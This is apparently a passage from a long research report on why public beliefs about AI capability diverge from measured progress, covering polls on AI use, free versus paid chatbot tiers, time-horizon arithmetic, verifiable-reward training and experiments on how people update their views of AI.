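score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, b is the probability a person assigns to a correct answer, and α is the weight on doubting the model when it is wrong. Vafa and colleagues averaged the scores and rescaled them to between 0 and 1. A user who would rely on a model only when at least 99% sure has an α of 99. GPT-4 had the best score of eight models (0.569) when the weights were equal (α = 1), but the worst (0.379) when α was 99. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

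That conclusion rests on a tiny difference, because GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the other seven models scored between 0.381 and 0.392. When α is this large, the score is roughly the average doubt people have about answers the model gets wrong. People therefore gave GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right, compared with 61% or 62% for the other models. These expectations also came from the statistical model that stood in for people at this stage. The firmer result is that people were poor at spotting wrong answers from every model, large or small.

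### Why people can also underestimate it

People expect an AI that is good at one task to be good at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants overestimated AI agents compared with themselves, and expected the agents' abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they were not. This expectation is reasonable for people, whose abilities are much more even than a model's.

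The same habit can lead people to underestimate AI when the answer they happen to see is a silly mistake. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes two earlier studies, one by Papenmeier and colleagues and one by Raux and Dreyfuss, in which people judged a system less accurate after it failed at something easy than after it failed at something hard. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) notes that people usually overestimate a system but come to underestimate it when their first experiences reveal its weaknesses.

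An example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to be strong or weak, and expects a strong model to fail an easy question 2% of the time and a weak one 40% of the time. After seeing one failure, that person should put the chance that the model is strong at

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.40) ≈ 5%

But if strong models fail such questions 20% of the time, the right answer is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.40), or 33%. The person reasoned correctly from a false assumption about how AI fails, and so nearly dismissed a model that may be excellent.

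The same person can trust a chatbot's fluent but wrong answer about a medicine and refuse to believe that AI can do original mathematics. The experiments mostly measure whether people can tell when a particular answer is right, while the debate over hype is often about the hardest things the best models can do. Evidence that users are overconfident about answers therefore does not show that the public overestimates frontier models.

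### How much of the lag has anyone measured?

None of these polls can be used to measure how long public perception lags behind AI capability. A pollster would have to ask the same question about a specific ability for several years, and researchers would have to establish when AI acquired it. The lag would be the time between that date and the date when most people noticed.

YouGov asked how well AI creates software in two surveys, one before and one after November 2025, when coding agents became dependable enough for some professionals to use every day. The share who rated AI above professional programmers rose from 29% to 34%, which is within the margin of error, and 24% rated it below them in 2026. It is unclear which answer was right. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before the second survey, succeeded about half the time at tasks that take an expert twelve hours. An informed person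 could have rated it above a professional because it was so fast, or below one because it failed so often.

Gallup's figures cover three years but mostly concern driving and advice, for which nobody has a measure of progress like METR's. The question about homework is the most informative. In 2023 the best models often failed at competition mathematics, and by the summer of 2026 they were solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve. The share of Americans who thought AI was better than people at helping with homework rose by 3 points. Some of those who disagreed may have been thinking of cheating, or of a teacher's patience, but it is hard to believe that so small a change reflects how much the models improved.

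Beliefs about AI's ability moved by a few points in the polls while its measured abilities multiplied. The inference that these beliefs are now too low is fairly safe for mathematics and programming but doubtful for therapy or running a business. How long public beliefs take to catch up is unknown. The polls all predate the mathematical results of autumn 2026, which would make a good test because a pollster could ask whether AI has solved a famous open problem, and both the right answer and the date of the solution would be known.

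## How far are the AI products most people use from the best available?

The people who answer polls about AI probably include few who have used the models that set the records. Most AI users use a free chatbot or come across AI in a search engine or office program they already had. By late 2026, free ChatGPT users had a recent model, though a smaller one than subscribers had, and the difference was probably modest for everyday questions. More importantly, most people have never used the features in which AI has advanced most, such as agents.

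### What people use and who pays for it

For a poll designed by Epoch AI, the polling company Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 American adults from a randomly recruited panel in early March 2026 which AI services they had used in the past week. About half had used at least one.

| Service | Used in the past week | Pays for a subscription | Employer or school pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 31% | 4% | 3% |
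| Google Gemini | 21% | 3% | 3% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 11% | 5% | 10% |
| Grok | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Claude | 3% | 1% | 1% |

At most about a quarter of ChatGPT's American users that week were subscribers, and that assumes every subscriber used it. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* put the share of all ChatGPT users who paid at about 5% in April 2025. More people had a Copilot subscription than had used Copilot that week. Microsoft bundles it with its office software, so many people have it without having chosen it.

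Many users of AI products never open a chatbot. Ipsos found that 47% of Gemini users had seen an AI-generated answer at the top of a Google search, while 39% had typed a question into Gemini itself. Among Copilot users, 61% had used it inside another Microsoft product, such as Word or Excel. Among the 8% of adults who had used Meta AI, 55% had done so through WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook or Messenger. Search summaries must reach more people than the Gemini figure shows, because Ipsos asked only people who had already said they used Gemini, and someone who reads a summary above the search results may not think of that as using an AI service.

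Most people also use AI lightly. A third of people who had used AI in the past week did so on only one day, and 62% said they had given it only one or two quick tasks on their busiest day. Four in five had at some point used AI to look something up, but only 37% had used it for technical work such as programming or data analysis. Only 9% of users, or 4% to 5% of all adults, had ever used an agent.

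Other polls give higher figures for overall use. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) found that 65% of American adults had used AI during one week in May. According to PPC Land, the same survey put ChatGPT use at 43%, up from 36% in February, so part of the difference from March is probably real growth. Epoch AI began a monthly series in October with 2,015 adults, described in *Polling on AI usage* (2026), but it changed several questions, including the one about who pays, so the results can't be treated as a direct continuation of the March figures.

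People on paid plans are more likely to use AI for work. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) looked at employed people who had used AI in the past week. Among those on free plans, 38% used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for it themselves and 76% of those whose employers paid. Epoch AI says that employers may encourage use by buying subscriptions, or workers may ask for one when they reach the free version's limits. In Epoch AI's next poll, in July, 469 of the 1,103 employed adults had used AI at least partly for work in the past seven days.

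Popularity is a poor guide to which product has the best model. Willison reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on Artificial Analysis' index, against 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Yet earlier that year, in March and April, only 3% to 4% of American adults used any version of Claude in a given week, according to Epoch AI.

### What a ChatGPT subscription adds

OpenAI brought its GPT-6 models to all ChatGPT users in October 2026. News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026) reports that subscribers got GPT-6 Sol for ordinary conversation, while people on the free plan and on Go, which may carry ads, got GPT-6 Luna. The table combines this with what OpenAI had introduced since July.

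| | Free plan | Plus ($20 a month) and Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Text chat | GPT-6 Luna, unlimited | GPT-6 Sol |
| Harder questions | A "Think" button | A slider with several levels of reasoning |
| Voice | GPT-Live-1 mini | GPT-Live-1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model in September | Not included | Included, up to a limit |

OpenAI released its first GPT-6 models to paying customers in September, and free users got GPT-6 Luna about a month later. The previous generation followed a similar schedule. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) explained in July that free users could not use the flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. They got the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna in August.

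A model's name can be misleading, though. In August OpenAI tuned a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation and offered it only in ChatGPT's chat section. Codex and ChatGPT Work, a tool for delegating office tasks, kept a different version under the same name. A benchmark result for "GPT-5.6 Sol" may therefore not apply to the version a subscriber used in chat.

Many people don't know which version they have. In the March poll, 18% of AI users said a service switched them to a less capable or slower model at least once a month, and another 25% were unsure whether this happened to them. Of the people with a ChatGPT subscription, 30% could not say which one.

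Nobody appears to have published an independent test that compares the free and paid versions of a chatbot, as ordinary users receive them, on the same questions. The closest is an internal evaluation in OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), which used financial, medical and legal questions that required factual detail. Luna's answers contained at least one factual error about 62% less often than those of the older GPT-5.5 Instant, and Sol's about 68% less often.

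On these questions, Luna gave a faulty answer about 19% more often than Sol (38/32 ≈ 1.19). The free plan had used GPT-5.5 Instant until then, so the free update helped its users much more than then buying a subscription would have. But OpenAI published only these relative figures. If GPT-5.5 Instant made errors in 30% of its answers, the rate would be about 11% for Luna and 10% for Sol, a difference few users would notice. The evaluation also did not cover long tasks, where a stronger model can have a larger advantage.

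Products that carry out long tasks have far fewer users than ChatGPT itself. In October, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, while Codex and ChatGPT Work together had 40 million active users, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6免费开放，重置额度+1* (2026) ("GPT-6 opens to free users, plus one quota reset"). That is about one for every 30 ChatGPT users, although OpenAI may not count "active" users weekly.

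AI built into another product can be up to date. According to Epoch AI, Google's "AI mode", a conversational form of search, ran on Gemini 3, then Google's best model, when it opened to the public in December 2025. ChatGPT's voice mode, by contrast, fell almost two years behind.

### The old model behind ChatGPT's voice

In April 2026, Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on "a much older, much weaker model" than the text version, though people might expect the AI that talks to be the most advanced. When asked, voice mode gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024, which placed it in the era of GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

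Paying subscribers also got older models in voice mode. While text users already had GPT-5.1, subscribers' voice sessions began with GPT-4o and switched to the smaller GPT-4o mini when their allowance ran out, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s voice mode just got a major upgrade*. Free users got GPT-4o mini from the start.

The technology helps explain the delay. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the original voice mode as a chain of three models. One turned speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a third read it aloud. This let people talk to a frontier model, but with long pauses. The next version, Advanced Voice Mode, handled sound within a single model. This made it faster, but OpenAI could not simply swap in its latest text model.

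GPT-Live, which OpenAI released on 8 July 2026, uses two models. One listens and talks continuously, and passes questions that need a search or more reasoning to a text model in the background. OpenAI can replace the text model without rebuilding the voice model. At launch the text model was GPT-5.5, but the free version used only the faster GPT-5.5 Instant.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-Live-1 at its highest reasoning setting scored 84.2% on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, compared with 45.3% for Advanced Voice Mode. Willison had mostly stopped using the old voice mode because its weak model made it a poor tool for thinking through ideas. He later had an hour-long conversation with the new one while walking his dog.

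OpenAI says more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT, but that figure includes people using dictation, which only turns speech into a written question. The number who judged AI by the old voice model must therefore be lower, though it could still be tens of millions.

### How few people used reasoning

Until August 2025, ChatGPT subscribers who wanted a reasoning model usually had to select it from a menu. With GPT-5, ChatGPT began choosing automatically when to reason at length. A few days after the release, Sam Altman said the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Willison (2025) quoted these figures and took them as a sign of how few people had used the menu to upgrade from GPT-4o.

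On a typical day before GPT-5, 93% of Plus subscribers did not use the reasoning models they were paying for. The sudden rise in their use probably came from GPT-5's automatic model selection, since millions of people are unlikely to have learned about reasoning models in the same week. Daily figures leave out occasional users. If the same people opened ChatGPT every day, a daily share of 7% could mean that anywhere from 7% (the same users each day) to 49% (different users each day) used reasoning in a week.

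In January 2026, OpenAI tried to measure the gap between what AI can do and what typical users do with it in *Ending the Capability Overhang*. It counted reasoning tokens, which a model produces before it starts its answer, and looked only at Plus subscribers so that it was comparing users on the same plan. A subscriber who used more reasoning tokens than 95% of the others used seven times as many as the median subscriber.

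The total depends on how many messages people send as well as on how hard the model works on each one:

reasoning tokens = messages × reasoning tokens per message

OpenAI says heavy users used almost three times as many tokens per message. If these are the same people behind the sevenfold gap, they also sent about two and a half times as many messages, which would account for nearly half of that gap on a multiplicative scale. OpenAI's employees used 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical subscriber, and more than five times as many per message.

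A person who uses more tokens is not necessarily more skilled. The model determines how much it writes, and it may use many tokens on a confused request that a better-informed user would have put clearly. More reasoning also doesn't always produce a better result, as GPT-6 Astra's results on the two ARC-AGI-3 setups showed.

OpenAI's comparison of countries has a similar weakness. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of reasoning, but OpenAI acknowledges that $20 a month is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so the people who pay it there may be unusually heavy users.

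OpenAI also has an obvious interest in concluding that people should use more AI. heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out that OpenAI would be the main beneficiary, and that its report promotes a programme for selling AI to governments. OpenAI presents it as a problem that 19% of active Enterprise users had never used data analysis, but heise replies that some of them may have no data to analyse. The 14% who had never used reasoning are stronger evidence of underuse, because reasoning is useful in most kinds of office work.

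OpenAI cites a survey in which workers who used more advanced features reported saving more time. This correlation may simply reflect that people whose work suits those features use them more. In the July poll, Epoch AI found that roughly one in six tasks workers did with AI took longer than before, and that the share was similar whether AI did part of the task or most of it.

### What a delay of a few months means

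When AI improves quickly, a product that is only months old can be far behind. If time horizons double every d months, a product that is L months behind the frontier has this fraction of the best model's horizon:

2^(−L/d)

The table uses the doubling times of four and seven months discussed earlier. The last delay is the age of GPT-4o in April 2026, and the others are illustrations.

| Months behind | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
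|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59% | 74% |
| 8 | 25% | 45% |
| 12 | 13% | 30% |
| 23 | 2% | 10% |

Even 2% was too high for the old voice mode. METR estimated time horizons of about 6 minutes for GPT-4o and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a ratio of 1 to 120, or less than 1%. The gap grew this large because horizons doubled about every three months in that period. METR also gave the models it tested programming tools, which a voice conversation did not offer.

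If a product stays the same number of months behind the best model, the gap between their time horizons still grows in hours. If horizons double every four months, a product eight months behind has a quarter of the best model's horizon. That is 15 minutes when the best model's horizon is one hour and 10 hours when it is 40 hours, so the gap widens from 45 minutes to 30 hours.

Yet a user may notice hardly any difference. Suppose, as in the earlier example of METR's curve, that a model's odds of success double each time the task gets half as long. The two products would then succeed at these rates:

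| Task length for a human expert | Best model (40-hour horizon) | Product 8 months behind (10-hour horizon) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| 1 hour | 98% | 91% |
| 10 hours | 80% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 20% |

Real models fail at some short tasks more often than this, particularly ones with images. But someone who gives AI one or two quick tasks a day could use both products for months without learning which was better, while someone who gives them ten-hour programming jobs would find out within days. Buying access to the best model would therefore do little to change most people's impression of AI unless they also gave it harder work.

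### Cheap models catch up quickly

Cheap models have been taking less time to catch up with the best ones. The clearest evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Because many companies can offer the same model, competition tends to keep its price down.

yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, matches each leading open model with the first closed model to reach the same score on Artificial Analysis' index. The gap peaked at nearly ten months around December 2024 and later narrowed to between two and three and a half. On its own index, Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced its model Kimi K3, the newsletter Interconnects estimated that the gap had shrunk from between six and nine months to between three and five.

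These estimates may understate how far open models lag, because developers can tune a model to do well on well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on those with private questions. The analysis covers a period before the Kimi K3 models, so the gap on private questions may have narrowed since. The gap also varies by field. In October, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

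Most people don't use the best open model, so its lag behind the best available model may differ from that of a free chatbot. But closed models also get cheaper quickly. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as intelligent as GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price per token. Willison notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, costs the same as GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, which was the only model that scored higher on Artificial Analysis' index when K3.1 Pro came out.

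For many routine tasks, much cheaper models are good enough. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that they can cost up to 50 times less, and compared using a frontier model for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods".

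## Why do people looking at the same technology reach opposite conclusions?

People who use AI for easy tasks have little reason to notice when the best models improve. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, September 2026) illustrates the result with two imaginary people. One is a mid-career manager who has little time to experiment with AI, uses it mostly to search and write better emails, and doesn't understand the hype. The other works at Anthropic, watches AI improve all day, and spends evenings and weekends with similar people discussing whether it will cure cancer or destroy humanity.

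The employee has access to better models than the manager, but the difference in their work probably matters more. The manager asks for things AI already did fairly well a year ago, while the employee sees it do the kind of work where it has improved fastest.

### Karpathy's account

Andrej Karpathy, who had spoken of a "decade of agents" six months earlier, gave the best-known version of this explanation on 9 April 2026. He thought two groups were talking past each other. The first had tried free ChatGPT at some point in the previous year, or had seen videos of its voice mode failing at silly questions, and judged AI by those mistakes. The second paid for the best agents, used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research, and had watched an agent work alone for an hour and reorganise an entire code base. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*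 names GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6 as the models the second group was using.

Karpathy claimed that many people judge AI by old or free products. He also claimed that even the best models have improved most at technical work, so someone who pays $200 a month but asks only for advice or help with writing will still miss most of the progress.

The first claim has weakened since April, because OpenAI replaced the old voice model in July and gave free users a GPT-6 model in October. It also does not cover the half of American adults who had not used AI in the week before the March Ipsos poll. Only about 50 million people subscribed to OpenAI's products in June, according to Michigan Public (2026), but a subscription would not help the manager much, because stronger models are hardly better at short, easy tasks.

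The second claim therefore has to explain most of the disagreement, and it depends on how developers train the models.

### Why checkable work improves faster

To train a model with verifiable rewards, a developer gives it a problem and has it make many attempts. A program then checks each attempt, either by comparing the final answer with the correct one or by running the code against tests, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes. *Writing-Zero* (2025) gives the simplest form of the reward rule, +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The training software then adjusts the model to make it more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts and less likely to repeat what it did in the others.

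Many training methods compare each reward with the average for the same problem. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

so a success beats the average by 2(1 − p) and a failure falls short of it by 2p. On a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, a success counts for 1.8 and a failure for only 0.2, which means that the model learns a lot from the rare attempt that works. If it never succeeds, every attempt is average and it learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems that are hard but not hopeless, and can move on to harder ones as the model improves. The program that checks the answers doesn't have to be cleverer than the model, so this process can continue past the level of human experts.

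In an earlier essay that Willison quotes, Karpathy wrote that this kind of practice requires a model to be able to start again, make a great many attempts, and have them scored automatically. Programming meets all three conditions, but the manager's emails meet none well, because nobody can send a thousand versions of the same email to the same client and compare the replies.

A developer can have people or another model judge the emails instead, but judges make mistakes. If a judge picks the better of two drafts 60% of the time, the wrong rewards cancel out most of the right ones, and the push towards better writing is only a fifth as strong as a perfect judge would give (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2). If the mistakes follow a pattern, the model learns that too. For example, a judge who slightly prefers long drafts will train a model to be long-winded.

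Researchers are trying to get round this by splitting a vague judgement into smaller ones. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a method that gives each question its own checklist and rewards the model for the items its answer satisfies. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys such work, including versions for creative writing and long documents. It reports one study in which combining checklists with verifiable rewards worked better than using either alone. The boundary between the two kinds of work can therefore move. But The Decoder reported in April that OpenAI's rumoured "universal verifier" for every field had not materialised, and researchers were still proposing new methods in November, in papers such as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026).

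Karpathy's other reason is that businesses pay more for programming than for advice or prose, so AI companies assign the largest share of their staff to improving their models' programming. This is plausible, and Karpathy has worked at OpenAI, but he gave no figures. Companies' choices can matter even where little money is involved. According to Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy's example in a later talk was chess, at which GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5. He took this as a sign that models become good at whatever their makers happen to include in the training.

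Benchmarks can't fully test this account, because most of the long-running ones cover mathematics and programming. Tasks that can be checked automatically are easy both to train on and to test, so AI could have become much better at giving advice without the improvement showing up in these benchmarks.

### The car wash question

In early 2026 a Mastodon user named Kevin asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four said to walk, which would leave the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) records that the post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

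Karpathy cited videos of voice mode failing this question as an example of people judging AI by outdated models. *The Car Wash Test* confirms that at least one popular video used a phone app's voice mode. But better models failed too. In the talk that Dubach describes, Karpathy called it "insane" that Claude Opus 4.7 could reorganise a hundred thousand lines of code and still tell him to walk. So the answer people laughed at may have come from one of the best models in the world.

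*The Model Says Walk* (2026) explains how the mistake happens. The researchers gave seven models three problems of this kind, including one about driving to a petrol station to fill the tank, and worded each in six ways. Six of the models got only 9 of 108 questions right in total, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B got 16 of 18. The researchers then varied the distance, which should make no difference if the car has to be there. The models leaned further towards driving than they did for a trip to a coffee shop, so the need for the car had some effect on their answers. But this effect was about the same size at every distance, and a short distance outweighed it. When the researchers hid the distance, every model moved towards driving.

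Many people also get the question wrong. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* had 10,000 people choose between walking and driving, and 71.5% chose to drive, a better result than 48 of the 53 models achieved. The rest chose to walk, which would leave them at the car wash without the car.

People often say that failures like this spread more easily than competent work. They might, because anyone can see in seconds that the answer is wrong, whereas only a programmer can tell whether an agent has reorganised a code base well. But nobody seems to have measured this, and alarming claims about AI's power also spread. Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could end humanity got 142 million views on X, according to VandeHei and Allen. The car wash question may not have changed many minds. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* notes that sceptics took the answers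 as confirmation of what they already thought.

### Judging AI as if it were a person

*Human Learning about AI Performance* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people assumed what is hard for a person is also hard for ChatGPT. Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 414 questions from school mathematics tests. It got 82% of them right, and did about as well on the questions that people find hard as on the easy ones. They then asked 911 people to predict how it had done. The average prediction was 80%, close to its actual score, but people expected it to get about 90% on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest.

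Their experiment also found the effect described earlier, in which failing an easy question damages people's opinion of a system more than failing a hard one. Right answers raised expectations more when the question was hard.

Judging AI in this way can lead people to opposite conclusions. A person who sees a model fail the car wash question concludes that it can't do anything difficult, while a programmer who sees it do a week's work in an hour concludes that it can run an office. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, a firm that reasons this way about replacing its workers with AI adopts it too late, then uses it for everything, including tasks that people still do better.

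*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment which suggests that people carry their opinions of an AI from one task to another. The 240 participants used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures, and the researchers fixed its accuracy separately for each task. For every 10 points higher that participants rated the AI at the end of one task, they expected 3 to 4 points more of it at the start of the next. Some carry-over is reasonable when the system is the same. But neither experiment studied programmers, so the claim that they in particular overestimate AI outside their own field is only a plausible conjecture. The complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra, which could solve extremely hard problems but was poor at working out what its users wanted, show how such an overestimate could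 happen.

### What insiders see, and whether people believe them

Companies also see models before the public does. VandeHei and Allen write that the big laboratories work with new models weeks before release and see early training data on later ones months in advance, so they often warn about progress nobody else can observe.

A head start of a few weeks gives an employee only a modest advantage. If time horizons double every four months, a model six weeks ahead of the public's has a time horizon about 30% longer (2^(1.5/4) ≈ 1.30), a far smaller difference than those between chatbots and agents. Early data on later models probably matter more, because they affect what the employee expects AI to do next year. The manager is judging what AI does today, while the employee is largely judging how it will develop, so they could agree on every fact about present models and still feel very differently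 about them.

Outsiders cannot check what the employee has seen. They can only decide whether to trust the person reporting it, who usually works for a company that profits from AI. VandeHei and Allen describe the problem this creates for the companies. If a company says that AI will soon be enormously powerful, people ask why it is racing to build the technology, and if it warns of catastrophe, critics hear hypocrisy or marketing.

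There is little direct evidence that the profit motive makes people doubt claims about AI. In the closest experiment, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against the participant's political party made it 28% less persuasive. This shows that people discount a source they think is against them, but the source was a chatbot and the suspected motive was political. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes another experiment, in which people did not become more worried about their jobs when told that human-level AI could arrive soon. They may not have believed the forecast, but the researchers did not test whether they found it credible.

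Distrust has some justification, given how often company leaders have promised too much, although they have forecast the models' progress better than most outsiders.

Louis Rosenberg, an AI researcher writing in VentureBeat, thinks that the public is in denial, and that talk of a bubble is a defence against the prospect of losing "cognitive supremacy" to machines. Rosenberg gives no evidence of this, and it doesn't fit the polls well. People in denial would presumably play down the threat, yet most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

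Insiders have blind spots too. The podcaster Rob Wiblin says that people who work on AI, himself included, are "completely out of touch" with how the public feels about it. The imaginary Anthropic employee, who talks about AI with the same kind of people at work and at the weekend, would rarely hear the manager's view.

None of this explains why experts who can use the same models disagree with one another. *AI 2027* differs from Narayanan and Kapoor mainly on how quickly society can change, and trying a better model would not settle that question.

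### Does experience change minds?

Polls can't show whether the manager and the employee would agree if the manager spent a month with the employee's tools. Heavy users rate AI more highly than other people do, but people who find it useful also become heavy users. To separate the effect of use on opinion from the effect of opinion on use, researchers have to assign AI use at random.

In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia tested whether using ChatGPT changes people's opinions of AI (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024). They encouraged about half of 1,041 working-age British adults to use it for three tasks: improving an email, comparing two arguments and answering questions about a difficult text. Afterwards, this group was 5 to 8 percentage points more likely than the other to think that AI would benefit them and others, and 7 to 10 points less likely to see it as a threat or want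 the government to limit it. Less than half an hour of use was enough to change some opinions. But everyone in the study already had a ChatGPT account, and the researchers asked whether AI was good or bad, not what it can do.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) tested the effect of choice directly. Participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a chatbot or a person, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Talking to the chatbot worked better only for people who had wanted it, which suggests that judging by voluntary users would overestimate how well it works for others. But talking to it also shifted the preferences of people who had not chosen it.

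Experience doesn't always raise people's expectations. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) studied students who wrote research proposals either with AI or only with other people. Those who worked with AI found that it helped more than they had expected but saved less time. Reviewers rated the two sets of proposals about equally. This is weak evidence, because the AI group had only 19 identifiable members. Using AI also doesn't guarantee an accurate opinion of it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimate how much AI helps with simple tasks.

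*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether stronger models change people's minds. In the study, 162 Americans each used one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 in one family and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4 in the other. Participants first read a web page introducing their model, but for two thirds of them the page described a stronger or weaker model than the one they were about to use. Everyone then worked with their model on an image, a job-related message and some humorous acronyms.

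In one study, people rated the intelligence of the AI model they were about to use. Those who had read about a stronger model than the one they were getting gave it 5.46 out of 7, and those who had read about a weaker one gave it 4.79. Using the model narrowed the gap but did not close it. People with better models produced better work, whatever they had read, but the quality of their work did not predict whether their opinion of the model rose or fell. That depended on whether the model had met their expectations and on how confident they felt using it.

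This is good evidence that people can benefit from a stronger model without noticing how strong it is, at least in one session of short creative tasks. The manager's emails are that sort of task. A programmer gets much clearer feedback, because the agent either fixes the bug or doesn't.

Some of the disagreement may come from people forming an impression of AI once and keeping it. Biswas and colleagues found that their participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as the evidence justified. A rough calculation suggests that this slowness matters less than failing to look again. Suppose the best model's time horizon doubles every four months, and someone who tries the best model that often closes only half the gap between belief and reality each time, measured in doublings. Their belief will settle between one and two doublings behind. Someone who tried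 AI once and never went back would be three doublings behind after a year, an underestimate by a factor of 8, and six behind after two years, a factor of 64.

Researchers don't seem to have published an experiment in which they gave randomly chosen people frontier agents to use on long tasks and asked them before and after what AI can do. *Anticipating AI*, a registered experiment on how beliefs about AI progress affect people's decisions about learning, was due to finish at the end of September 2026, but the researchers have kept its design secret to avoid influencing participants.

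So far, the evidence that stronger systems change minds comes from people who chose to use them, such as Willison and the other programmers who came to rely on agents after November 2025. These programmers had tried earlier versions on tasks long enough to show the difference, and they could check whether the code worked.
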